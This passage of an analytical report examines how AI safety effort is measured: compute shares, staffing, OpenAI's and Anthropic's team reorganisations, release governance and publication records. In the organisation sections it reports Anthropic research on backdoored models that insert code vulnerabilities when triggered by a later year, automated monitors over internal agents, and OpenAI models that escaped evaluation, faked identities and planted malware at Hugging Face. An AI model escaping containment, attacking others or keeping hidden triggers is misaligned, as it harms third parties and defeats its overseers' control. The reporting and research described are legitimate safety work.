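The 6% is a conservative figure. Soni reports that Anthropic counted computing as capabilities work when it served safety and capabilities equally. Glass.ai counted unclear cases as safety work, so the 3.4% of staff and the 6% of computing aren't comparable even as rough measures of effort. Some training makes a model both safer and more useful, so a lab could reclassify a large amount of computing as safety work by deciding that the safety benefit was slightly greater.

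Computing also measures some kinds of research better than others. A theorist may use almost none, while someone who tests a training method on a large model may need a great deal. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese report on the disclosure, relays Anthropic's caveat that safety research usually needs far less computing than training frontier models. A lab could therefore employ many safety researchers and still show a low percentage. OpenAI's 2023 promise to devote 20% of its computing to safety research is not directly comparable with the 6% figure, because it referred to all of the company's computing and not only the part used for research.

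The sample ran from 13 to 20 July. A large training run that week would have lowered safety's share, and extensive pre-release testing could have raised it. Anthropic intends to publish its measures regularly, which would show whether that week was typical. It also plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal data so they can monitor the measures.

Outside checks would be more useful if companies agreed on what to count. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition for laws or voluntary commitments that would limit the computing spent on making AI more capable. Counting everything an AI company does would be simplest, but the paper proposes a narrower definition, partly so that companies under a limit could use their spare computing for safety. The definition is meant to work even when companies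 relabel their projects to escape the limit, so Westover and Sheffield would rather count a harmless activity as capabilities work than miss one that speeds up AI progress. Anthropic's treatment of work with equal benefits shows a similar preference, but Anthropic judged for itself which work that was.

Staff counts may become less informative as AI does more of the work. According to the same disclosure, about 30,000 AI agents were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August 2026. The company had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, thezvi, citing Anthropic's share prospectus. Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude could complete most of a task from a general instruction while people supervised.

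Software does most of the supervision of these agents too. One system checked more than a billion of their decisions in August and blocked more than 20,000, or about one in 47,000. IT之家 reports that a second system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to human reviewers. A lab can greatly expand this kind of safety work without hiring anyone, and a headcount compiled by crawling LinkedIn would not change.

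### What Anthropic told investors

In June 2026, Anthropic filed a confidential draft of its prospectus, the description of its business and finances required before it could sell shares to the public. Reuters reviewed a draft in September. *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) reports that Anthropic did not disclose how much it spends on safety research. The company called its safety efforts "resource-intensive" and their returns uncertain, and said it had to divide limited funds between computing power, expensive AI talent and safety.

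The draft was much more specific about other costs. The Indian Express, drawing on the Reuters review, reports that computing and infrastructure cost $7.33 billion in 2025, or 58% of the $12.65 billion in operating expenses. An investor could not work out from the draft what share went to safety.

The July percentage can't supply the missing figure. Six per cent of $7.33 billion is about $440 million, but the $7.33 billion is for a different year and covers infrastructure and the computing used to serve customers as well as research. The calculation also leaves out salaries, which may be the larger cost for research that depends more on people than on machines.

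The public version, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), followed on 26 October. CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks* reports that Anthropic warns in the 335-page filing that new models could arrive too quickly for it to evaluate and safeguard them. Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI* adds Anthropic's warning that inadequate safety measures could lead to more incidents, new regulation and damage to its reputation. In these passages Anthropic treats safety as a condition of staying in business, which is a natural way to explain the expense to shareholders.

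Mowshowitz is less favourable, arguing in thezvi that Anthropic played down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices for safety because it wanted to sound as much like a normal company as possible. A spending figure would have helped readers judge whether he was right.

Anthropic was more precise about who would control such decisions. It is a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its stated public purpose and the interests of people it affects alongside shareholders' profits. A special share gives its seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters put to shareholders. The founders can therefore outvote other shareholders who want the company to spend less on safety to increase profits, or who want it to spend more.

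## How the labs organise safety work

Founders and boards ultimately decide how much a lab spends on safety, but a researcher who wants to change or delay a model has to start with a manager. It therefore matters who that manager is and what else they have to deliver. OpenAI has changed who its safety researchers report to several times since 2023, and the press has followed the changes closely.

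### OpenAI's teams from 2023 to early 2026

Dave Willner, OpenAI's head of trust and safety, stepped down in July 2023. OpenAI gave up looking for a successor and divided the work among three groups, according to *OpenAI split its trust and safety team* (2023). Safety Systems worked on releasing models safely, Preparedness assessed the risks of new models, and Superalignment worked on AI systems more intelligent than people.

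OpenAI had announced the Superalignment team that July in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023). Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, and Jan Leike, the head of alignment, led the team. Members of the existing alignment team joined, along with researchers from elsewhere in the company. Methods such as RLHF depend on people judging a model's answers, and OpenAI expected this to fail once models became much more intelligent than their judges.

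The plan was to build an AI system about as good at alignment research as a person, and then use a great deal of computing power to multiply its work. The team would need to train the system on tasks that people find hard to judge, using other AI systems to help evaluate the answers. The team would then search the system's behaviour and internal workings for problems. As a final check, researchers would deliberately train misaligned models to see whether their tests caught them. In the AXRP podcast interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023), Leike said the team aimed to solve the problem by mid-2027.

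In July 2023, OpenAI promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date", to be spent over four years. Because "to date" fixed the amount, its share of OpenAI's computing would shrink as the company acquired more. For example, if OpenAI's total had grown from 100 units to 400, the 20 promised units would have fallen from 20% of the total to 5%. OpenAI also promised the computing to the problem as a whole, not just to the new team. It called the team its "chief basic research bet" but expected many other teams to contribute, so it could have counted their computing too.

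The team seems to have received far less than it expected. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites people familiar with the team's work who said it never got the promised resources. OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips, according to Quartz's summary of Kahn's report. A later New Yorker investigation put the team's share at 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, according to daily.dev's *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here's what OpenAI actually spent*.

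Tech Brew reports that the New Yorker drew on memos by Sutskever and notes by Dario Amodei, a former OpenAI safety lead who now runs Anthropic. Amodei's notes can't support the 1% to 2% figure, because he left OpenAI before it made the promise. The low percentage alone doesn't prove that OpenAI broke its word, since its total computing was growing and most of the four years still lay ahead. The refused requests are better evidence, because it is hard to see why the leadership would keep turning down the team at the centre of the promise if it intended to keep it.

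In May 2024 Sutskever and Leike resigned and OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team. Goldman (2024) relayed a Bloomberg report that OpenAI would fold the team into its broader research efforts. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former employee, told Fortune (2024) that about 30 people at OpenAI had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can, and that only about 16 were left by that August. His count covered everyone at the company who worked on such questions, so the Superalignment team probably had no more than 30 members.

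Preparedness also lost its leader that year, though the team continued. Aleksander Mądry, who had set it up in 2023, moved to a different role in OpenAI's research organisation, as Palazzolo reported in *OpenAI Removes AI Safety Leader Mądry, a Onetime Ally of CEO Altman*.

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, led by Miles Brundage, advised the company on how prepared it and the rest of the world were for AGI. Its work was closer to AI governance than to alignment research. Brundage left in October 2024, according to a timeline in Gizmodo, and OpenAI closed the team. The company does not appear to have published the team's size or a reason for closing it.

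Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had announced the Mission Alignment team under Joshua Achiam a month earlier, on 25 September 2024. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* describes its purpose as promoting the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. This work is different from making a model follow instructions, but the team's name makes the two easy to confuse. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team*, a news report from February 2026, calls it the "Alignment team".

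OpenAI disbanded Mission Alignment in early 2026 and moved its six or seven members to other parts of the company. A spokesperson said they were doing similar work but couldn't say where. Achiam became "chief futurist", a role studying how AI would change the world.

### The merger of July 2026

Achiam held the new title for about five months. In July 2026 he told colleagues that he would leave OpenAI after nine years of safety research there. The same week, Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, told staff that he was leaving too. Heidecke had joined as a safety analyst in 2021 and taken over Safety Systems in 2024. His responsibilities included model alignment, training rewards based on written rules, and tests for dangerous capabilities, according to *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026).

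Heidecke's announcement followed a reorganisation, which *OpenAI's Head of Safety Is Leaving the Company* (Zeff, 2026) describes from an internal memo. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who went from vice-president of research and head of alignment to vice-president of research and safety. Saachi Jain, who had led safety teams at the company, became interim head of safety systems under Glaese.

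Chen's stated reason was that OpenAI was training models more often and releasing them sooner, which made safety work harder to coordinate. Chen told Zeff that safety staff needed to be involved earlier and more directly in decisions about models, products and launches.

In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July and given its subjects, such as biology and cybersecurity, to senior staff in existing teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) repeated the story and later added a denial from OpenAI. A spokesperson said the team still existed and that its research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement all reported to Jain.

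The two accounts are nearly the same on who does the work, but they differ on whether several specialists with the same boss count as a team. Dylan Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness since February, stayed at OpenAI but moved to a narrower job studying AI systems that improve themselves.

According to the latest public description, the leaders for each kind of risk report to Jain, Jain reports to Glaese, and Glaese reports to Chen. This may already be out of date. Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cites a Wired report that the teams aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were still going through a messy reorganisation in August. In an update for the 2025 Paris AI summit, OpenAI (2025) explained that it also had platform safety teams, which write the rules for customers, watch for violations and pass on what they learn to the researchers.

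### Who can stop a model at OpenAI

Safety staff at OpenAI can delay a release by finding a problem, but they can't forbid the release. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* gives the central role to a Safety Advisory Group of staff from different parts of the company.

| Who | What they can do | Limits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety Advisory Group | Reviews test results and safeguards, asks for more tests, recommends for or against release | The leadership appoints its members for one-year terms and can decide without it |
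| Chief executive, or a delegate | Makes the final decision and may accept remaining risks | The board can reverse the decision |
| Board, through its Safety and Security Committee | Demands reports and reviews decisions | Steps in only "where necessary" |
| Any employee | Reports suspected violations and asks for a summary of test results | Has no vote |

Under the framework, the advisory group can't hold up a model by refusing to finish its review. Its influence comes from capability thresholds that OpenAI set in advance. OpenAI needs adequate safeguards before releasing a model that reaches the "High" level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. At the "Critical" level, it also needs them during development. A researcher who shows that a model has crossed one of these thresholds therefore triggers a requirement for safeguards.

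OpenAI allows itself to relax its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones. It must first confirm that the competitor has done so, judge that relaxing its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain stronger than the competitor's.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, adds a rule that the company won't deploy a model whose remaining risk is above an acceptable level. OpenAI wrote it to comply with Californian and European law, so it is a text that regulators can hold the company to. The document refers readers to the *Preparedness Framework* for the details, so the decision-makers are the same. It also lists a "Head of Preparedness" among the people who may propose changes. Since Scandinaro's move, it has been unclear who holds that post.

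Other companies have made similar promises. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists features that the policies share, including commitments to halt development if dangerous capabilities appear before the safeguards are ready. Someone inside the company still has to decide that this condition has been met.

### Anthropic's teams

Anthropic's alignment researchers work directly on its product, Claude. They train it, shape the character it presents to users and test the results, according to the company's *Alignment* page. Leike, who joined from OpenAI, manages at least part of this work. Andrea Vallone moved from OpenAI to the alignment team in January 2026 and reported to him, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI safety researcher joins Anthropic's alignment team*. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, September 2026) named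 Evan Hubinger as the lead for alignment science.

Besides the interpretability team, Anthropic has a Frontier Red Team, which tries to find out everything current models can do and predict what later ones will be able to do. A Societal Impacts team studies how AI affects people.

The organisation responsible for safeguards at Anthropic writes user policies and runs the safety mechanisms in the company's products. In 2025 Anthropic added a smaller research team to work with it. Anthropic named ten members, including the leader, Mrinank Sharma, and assigned them to make models harder to trick, automate the search for weaknesses, and monitor for both misuse and misalignment. Sharma left in February 2026, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's head of Safeguards Research warns of declining company values on departure*.

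Anthropic has had a team assigned specifically to criticise colleagues' work. Its leader described the arrangement in the talk *Alignment Stress-Testing at Anthropic*, given soon after the company revised its Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary commitments on catastrophic risks. The staff who tested a model wrote a report on its capabilities, and those who built the protections wrote one on the safeguards. The stress-testing team, which its leader called a "second line of defence", then looked for flaws in both reports. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated executive, made the final decision.

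The same team also did its own research, creating models with a particular fault, much as biologists breed mice with a disease, to see whether safety methods could detect or remove it. In one experiment, the researchers trained models to insert vulnerabilities into code when the prompt indicated a later year. Further training to make these models helpful, honest and harmless failed to remove the behaviour. The reviewers could use such known failures to test an argument that a model was safe. They could also show the results to executives who doubted that a pause was worthwhile.

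In early 2026 Anthropic withheld its Claude Mythos model from general release because it was so good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The company gave more than 50 organisations access so they could strengthen their defences. Observer's *The 14 Executives Now Driving Anthropic's Future After Its Labs Buildout* (2026) attributes the decision to withhold the model to Anthropic Labs, a unit that develops experimental products. Ben Mann, who leads Labs with Mike Krieger, had previously worked on alignment and harm mitigation. If Observer is right, a product unit imposed one of the clearest restraints on a model in the company's history, although the chief executive must also have been involved in a decision of that size.

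### Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI

In 2024 Google DeepMind kept AGI Safety and Alignment, which researched severe risks from future systems, separate from Gemini Safety, which did product work. This lets a researcher in AGI Safety and Alignment study a question for several years without having to fix the next Gemini release. But someone has to take the results to Gemini Safety before they affect a product that people use.

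For Meta and xAI, there is more evidence about safety commitments than about safety teams. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed the published plans of twelve companies, including these two, for managing catastrophic risks. It used 65 criteria, some of them about governance. Such plans describe what a company commits to do, but not how many people do the work or how much influence they have. McAleese's 2025 count included only five technical safety staff at Meta.

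### Embedded or separate

Chen argues that the merger lets safety researchers work beside the people training a model, so they learn of problems while there is still time to change the training. Anthropic gave similar reasons for putting its Safeguards researchers next to the staff who run its protections. The researchers would learn quickly whether their methods worked, and could pick up early signs of misalignment. A separate team may see a model only when it is nearly finished. The Next Web adds that colleagues can end up filing warnings with a central risk team and then forgetting about them.

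Critics of the merger worry about the chain of command. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, in the newsletter aidatumpoint, points out that OpenAI's safety teams report to Glaese, who reports to Chen, the chief research officer. Chen is responsible for producing new models and says OpenAI is producing them faster than before. A safety researcher who asks for a delay is therefore asking Chen to fall behind schedule. Glaese's background in alignment should make it easier for researchers to be heard, but Glaese also reports to Chen and is now responsible for both research and safety.

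Superalignment is the natural test of whether a separate team has more power. It had its own leaders, including a co-founder of the company, and the company had publicly promised it resources. It still didn't get the chips, because the executives who allocated them also had products to build. The team could object, but its objections apparently changed little. A separate team needs a budget that other executives can't withhold.

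The case for embedding has had a less direct test. In 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open-source AI software. According to The Next Web, they coordinated with one another, faked identities and planted malware for months before anyone caught them. Most of this must have happened before the July merger, while Preparedness was still a named team with its own head, so having a specialist team clearly didn't guarantee an early warning.

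It would be unfair to blame Preparedness for that, however, because its job was to assess what models could do and design ways to contain the risks, not to watch every test as it ran. The episode supports Chen's argument only if researchers embedded in the evaluations would have noticed sooner, and nobody knows whether they would have.

In early August OpenAI slowed work on its next model after finding that the model's cybersecurity abilities had reached the Critical level. This is the best evidence that the merged structure can still produce a delay. But the slowdown came only weeks after the reorganisation, so it can't show how the structure will work once people have settled into it, and OpenAI has not said who made the decision. The thresholds also predate the merger, and the 2025 framework requires safeguards during development for any model at the Critical level, so the written rule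 may have mattered more than the reporting lines.

Under the old structure, the framework left the assessment to the advisory group and the final decision to the chief executive. The Next Web therefore overstates the Preparedness team's power when it argues that a named team "owned" the decision that a model had become too dangerous. But having a named team gave regulators, journalists and colleagues someone to question afterwards. When several specialists each handle one subject, it is harder to find out who considered the combined risk.

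Anthropic's stress-testing team was a compromise between the two arrangements. Its members worked inside the company and could see the evidence, but they reviewed reports that other people had written. Their jobs still depended on the same chief executive who made the final decision.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes a pilot, announced in November 2026, in which staff from METR, Goodfire, Apollo Research and Transluce examine the company's model alignment, safeguards and monitoring systems. They work in a secure environment on OpenAI's premises and can talk to employees. They get much of the access of an embedded researcher without having a manager at OpenAI. The pilot's rules cover disputes, conflicts of interest and publication, and include cooling-off periods. The reviewers' independence will depend on how the publication rules work in practice, as METR's earlier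 experience with OpenAI's lawyers showed.

### When a reorganisation means less safety work

The Next Web counts Preparedness as the third safety structure that OpenAI has taken apart, after Superalignment and AGI Readiness. The count leaves out Mission Alignment and includes a team that OpenAI says still exists. Depending on whether one counts those two, the total could be two, three or four, and it would be a poor measure of how much safety work the company does.

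The closure of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team is the weakest evidence of decline. The team had at most seven people, and its main task was not technical research. OpenAI says they continued similar work elsewhere but has not said where, so the claim is hard to check. Even if all of them had stopped, the effect on alignment research would have been small.

Nobody on Preparedness appears to have lost a job. If the same people run the same tests, the amount of work hasn't changed, although coordination between subjects may be worse. Scandinaro's new assignment might even increase OpenAI's attention to self-improving AI.

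Departures around a reorganisation are also hard to interpret when many other people are leaving. Business Insider counted twelve executives who left OpenAI in 2026, including the chief revenue officer and a former chief operating officer. One person familiar with the company told Axios that people there saw the departures as a long-overdue removal of weak leaders. This insider's opinion may be self-serving, but it shows why Heidecke's exit in the month of the merger doesn't establish that he objected to it.

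Superalignment is different because evidence besides the team's dissolution suggests that OpenAI reduced its effort. The team's leaders had already resigned, and according to Kahn's sources, the company had long been refusing it computing power. Kokotajlo also estimated that nearly half of the AGI safety staff had left.

Some evidence suggested that OpenAI put more effort into safety after the 2026 merger. In August Altman said that OpenAI had moved "a lot of compute" to alignment research and to new systems for monitoring its models, and the company put its largest reinforcement-learning runs on hold until it had better safeguards, according to thezvi. OpenAI took these steps after its models attacked another company, so the merger may have had nothing to do with them. Altman's "a lot" can't be compared with the 20% that OpenAI promised in 2023.

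## What publication records show about universities, companies and topics

Papers are the best public record of what safety researchers produce, and they usually list the authors' employers. Anyone who counts papers has to decide which ones are about safety, which institutions get the credit, and how to sort them by topic, and each decision can change the result a great deal.

### Finding the papers

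In *AI safety*, an early attempt to measure the field through publication records, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three academic databases for work published from 1985 to 2019 on about a dozen topics. They adjusted their queries until about 90% of sampled results were relevant. They found that output had grown strongly since 2015, mainly because of research on interpretable and explainable AI, and that there were hardly any papers on AI policy before 2018.

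A relevance rate of 90% doesn't show how many safety papers the queries missed, and it depends on what counts as relevant. The query for robustness was only "adversarial examples", meaning inputs altered to fool a model. *Expert Systems with Applications* published 249 of the technical papers, more than any other journal, and 738 papers had genetic algorithms as a keyword. Most of the people who wrote these papers probably had no connection with the field that one newsletter could cover in 2020.

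Keyword searches for alignment research also pick up papers on other subjects. *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment* (2026) searched 37,260 abstracts on language technology and found 1,089 that matched at least two alignment keywords. Annotators then read 790 titles and abstracts and judged that only 497, or 63%, were about alignment.

Researchers can avoid such false matches by reviewing each paper themselves, but they may still miss relevant papers. In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) found 80 relevant papers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI between January 2022 and July 2024. The first version left out some papers because of an error in their code. After they corrected it, Arthur Conmy said in a comment on Stein-Perlman's post about the study, *IAPS* (2024), that the data still lacked about half of Google DeepMind's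 interpretability output.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project of CSET, trained a classifier to identify AI safety articles. Staff labelled some articles by hand, wrote keyword rules that imitated their judgement, and used those rules to label many more articles for training the model. According to ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket*, the model found about 45,000 safety articles from 2018 to 2023, roughly 2% of all AI research. ETO deliberately chose a broad definition, so the total includes work on robustness, explainability and bias by people who may never use the word "safety". By contrast, the *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* lists 34 papers on testing models' capabilities and 13 on testing their autonomy.

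### Who gets the credit

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared research from five companies and six universities. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities were Berkeley, Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford and the University of Washington. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research.

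| | Six universities | Five companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safety papers before adjustment | 795 | 383 |
| Safety papers after dividing credit among authors | 438 | 255 |
| Safety's share of their generative AI papers (adjusted) | 12% | 16% |
| Citations per generative AI paper (adjusted) | 22 | 78 |

Strauss and colleagues credited each institution with a fraction of each paper equal to its share of the authors. A paper with four authors, two of them at OpenAI, adds half a paper to OpenAI's total. Counting this way lowers the university total by 45% and the company total by 33%, so the university papers had a larger share of authors from elsewhere.

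After the adjustment, the companies have 37% of the safety papers in the sample. That isn't their share of all safety research, because the sample leaves out every other university. In ETO's online almanac, the ten most productive companies appear on at most 1,790 of roughly 56,000 safety articles from 2019 to 2024, or about 3%. Universities publish more than companies, but the size of their lead depends almost entirely on how safety is defined and which institutions are counted.

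Some authors and employers don't fit the categories. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who studies the links between AI safety and ethics, lists both Carnegie Mellon and Google DeepMind as employers, but Strauss and colleagues allowed only one per author. Maganur and Kejriwal (2026), in *Structural shifts in institutional participation and collaboration*, used a language model to sort AI preprints into academic, industrial and mixed. The model correctly classified 93 of the 100 papers they checked, but they had no category for nonprofits or government institutes. They counted addresses ending in .gov as academic and left unclear .org addresses unclassified. The missing categories matter more for safety than for AI in general, since half of the evaluation staff in McAleese's count worked for the British government.

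### What companies and universities study

The companies in Strauss and colleagues' sample concentrated on alignment and on testing and evaluation. Because of this work, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind received more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. Their true lead is larger, because the data omit about 13,000 citations to an OpenAI paper on training models to follow instructions. By comparison, all the OpenAI research in the sample has about 17,700 citations. Universities led most clearly in ethics and bias.

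The companies' lead in alignment partly reflects how hard it is to separate safety work from product work. Strauss and colleagues define alignment to include making AI systems "functional, helpful, and harmless", so a paper that mainly improves a chatbot can count as alignment research.

Delaney and colleagues used a narrower definition, limited to technical work against large-scale accidents and misuse, and found a similar concentration. Of their 80 company papers, 39% were about improving human feedback, 24% about interpretability, 13% about robustness and 11% about safety evaluations. Only one was about building deliberately flawed models to test safety methods, which Anthropic's stress-testing team does. None was about control or the safety of several AI systems interacting.

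They attribute the pattern to what companies gain from research. Human feedback makes a product more useful and less likely to embarrass the company, whereas research on interacting systems did little for the products of 2024. They expected research on flawed test models, interacting systems and inherently safe designs to progress slowly without outside funding. Their data stop in July 2024, before companies began to run thousands of AI agents, so the incentive to study interacting systems may have changed.

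Strauss and colleagues also searched all the generative AI papers for terms linked to risks in everyday use. Overall, the universities published 2.3 papers for each company paper. Their lead was much larger in medicine (53 papers to 9) and misinformation (53 to 8), but small in factual and coding errors (28 to 24). Strauss and colleagues blame these gaps on commercial incentives and on a belief in existential risk that leads researchers to look for danger in the model rather than in how people use it.

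These counts cover what companies publish, which may differ from what they study. Only four papers in the database dealt with moderation and filtering, yet Anthropic has an organisation for safeguards. Companies have records of how people use their models, so they can investigate problems in daily use without disclosing them.

### How often they write together

Strauss and colleagues found "surprisingly little co-authorship" between the universities and companies they studied, but gave no number. Their sample covered only eleven institutions, so they could not see partnerships with any others. Maganur and Kejriwal, who studied AI research in general, found much more co-authorship. Of the 28,370 AI preprints from 2025 whose authors' employers they could identify, 26% had both academic and industry authors. About 10,000 had a company author, and three-quarters of those also had a university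 author.

Another 16,462 preprints had no clear affiliation. When Maganur and Kejriwal checked 50 of them by hand, 30% were joint work, so these preprints probably don't follow a very different pattern.

They nevertheless conclude that collaboration is "suppressed", because they compare it with the level expected if authors formed teams at random. If 80% of authors are academics and 20% work in industry, a random team of five has a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵ − 0.2⁵) of including both. Collaboration was below the random level in all the large subfields they examined. But people mostly write with colleagues and students, so this is normal and doesn't show that anything prevents universities and companies from working together. Joint papers also don't capture the ideas that academics take with them when they move to a lab.

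### How much comes from China

ETO's almanac gives the following figures for English-language safety articles from 2019 to 2024. "Highly cited" means the top 10% of each year's articles by citations.

| Country | Articles | Share of all articles | Growth, 2019–2024 | Share of highly cited articles |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | 11,829 | 21% | 66% | 30% |
| China | 6,772 | 12% | 365% | 16% |
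| Germany | 2,588 | 5% | 139% | 5% |
| United Kingdom | 2,471 | 4% | 119% | 6% |
| India | 2,327 | 4% | 1,481% | 2% |
| Canada | 1,486 | 3% | 137% | 4% |

China is well ahead of every country except the United States, and its output has grown much faster than America's. Its share is larger among highly cited articles than among all articles. Tsinghua University in Beijing has 145 highly cited articles, more than any other organisation, although Carnegie Mellon has more articles in total. ETO leaves out work published only in Chinese, so China's true share is probably higher.

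The American share is harder to interpret. It was 30% in ETO's earlier release, which covered 2018 to 2023, and that would be about 13,500 articles. The newer figure is lower even though it covers a later period in a growing field. American output can't have both shrunk and grown by 66%, so ETO's database or its handling of missing affiliations has probably changed. Comparing the two releases would exaggerate the decline in America's share.

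A minority of the Chinese articles are about the most advanced models. *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024) counted nearly 15 Chinese technical papers a month on frontier AI safety over the preceding six months, while ETO's broader count averages 94 a month over six years. The 2024 report named 11 key research groups behind much of the frontier work. McAleese's technical table had only one, so his count almost certainly misses most of China's safety researchers.

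### Overlap with AI ethics

AI ethics researchers mostly study how systems already in use harm people, such as through racial bias or decisions that nobody can appeal. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) compared 1,775 ethics papers from two specialist conferences with 1,780 safety papers, some from an existing collection and others from 35 labs and individual researchers. They built the two sets separately, so the similar totals don't show that the fields are the same size.

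A language model scored how closely each safety or ethics paper engaged with the other field and how far it combined the two fields' ideas. By these scores, 95.4% of the papers did little of either. Of the other 163, 72 placed the two fields' concerns side by side without much discussion, 59 tried to connect them, and 32 attacked the other field's approach. Safety papers mentioned ethics more often than ethics papers mentioned safety (40% compared with 25%), but usually in passing.

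The 95.4% figure is weak evidence of hostility, since a paper on a technical fault has little reason to discuss another field's priorities. The smaller categories are less certain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh's scores at first agreed only moderately with the model's, and agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their judgements.

The fields share problems, such as how to explain a model's decisions and whether benchmarks measure what they should. They overlap most directly on human values. About 31% of the 59 connecting papers dealt with moral reasoning as a remedy, compared with 10% of the disengaged papers. None of the 59 dealt with making models robust to attack, which 20% of the disengaged papers addressed.

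*Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examines co-authorship in 6,442 conference papers from 2020 to 2025, classifying 2,874 as safety, 2,959 as ethics and 609 as both. Among authors with at least two papers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one field. The separate percentages for safety (73.5%) and ethics (68.2%) match that total exactly if the calculation divided authors into only two groups. In that case, about half of the collaborations would have stayed within one field by chance.

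Authors prefer co-authors from their own field, but the calculation seems to have dropped or reassigned everyone whose papers used terms from both fields. Those people were 51% of the authors with two or more papers, so the division between the fields looks less complete.

Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between safety and ethics research depends on very few people, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58% of the shortest co-authorship paths between the two fields. When they assigned the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 52.9%. Most of this concentration therefore comes from a few prolific authors connecting the whole network, and has little to do with the division between safety and ethics.

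### Why papers and headcounts disagree

Labs have several reasons not to publish. Delaney and colleagues mention that a paper can help competitors, give foreign governments useful knowledge, or teach attackers how to defeat a safeguard. Writing one also takes time. Strauss and colleagues found that Google DeepMind's generative AI publications fell steeply between 2023 and 2024, perhaps because the company wanted to protect its lead or had moved people to Gemini. Anyone counting its researchers by their papers would have wrongly concluded that many had left. McAleese relied partly on papers to estimate the size of the labs' safety teams, so his low figures may be undercounts for the same reason.

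Databases also omit some of what the labs do publish. Strauss and colleagues found no Anthropic papers in OpenAlex, their main source, so they collected them from the company's website. ETO's almanac doesn't list Anthropic or OpenAI among its ten leading companies, but it does list Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and appliances, with 93 articles.

Forum posts cause a similar problem. Juric and colleagues noted in 2020 that much interesting safety work appeared only in blogs and their comments. Strauss and colleagues counted research blog posts from Anthropic and OpenAI, but these university and company totals leave out independent researchers who post equally good work on the Alignment Forum.

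University papers raise the count. In Roytburg and Miller's data, 9,634 people had written only safety papers, 16 times McAleese's 604 technical FTEs. Most had just one paper in the data, and many were probably students or specialists in a neighbouring subject who wouldn't call themselves alignment researchers. The 1,233 people with two or more papers are still twice McAleese's figure, and that excludes authors who also wrote about ethics. Some of the 1,233 will have left the field or worked on safety part-time, but the number supports the complaint that McAleese missed many academics.

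Growth rates vary for the same reasons. ETO's count rose by 312% between 2018 and 2023, or 33% a year, which is close to the upper estimate of staff growth. *Whose Safety?* reports a 38-fold rise between 2020 and 2025, or 107% a year. Much of the faster growth probably comes from established machine-learning researchers who took up safety topics, or began to describe their existing work as safety, without changing jobs.

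## What researchers and employers say in surveys and interviews

Papers list their authors' names and employers. Surveys and interviews add some information about researchers' ages, politics and opinions of the field's prospects. But nobody has a complete list of alignment researchers to sample from, so each survey describes only the people who saw it and were willing to answer.

### Who the researchers are

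The most detailed survey dates from 2024. AE Studio, a technology company that also does alignment research, posted a form on LessWrong, a discussion site that many people in the field read, and promised to donate $40 to an AI safety organisation for each eligible response. Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) report in *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* that about 125 alignment researchers took part. The donations came to $3,720, which covers 93 responses, so some of the 125 may not have been eligible.

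Most respondents were under 30, and 84% were men. Berg and colleagues also report about nine men for every woman, which is consistent with the 84% figure only if about 7% of respondents were in neither group. About 55% called themselves progressive to some degree, and only four people called themselves conservative. Most were fairly new to the field, with roughly 40% having been involved for two years or more.

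These figures describe LessWrong readers better than they describe the field. Respondents named OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta among their employers, but not Google DeepMind, which has one of the larger safety teams. A professor who works on safety but never visits the site was unlikely to take part, so the field is probably older and more academic than the sample. No later survey seems to have covered the age, sex and politics of a comparable group.

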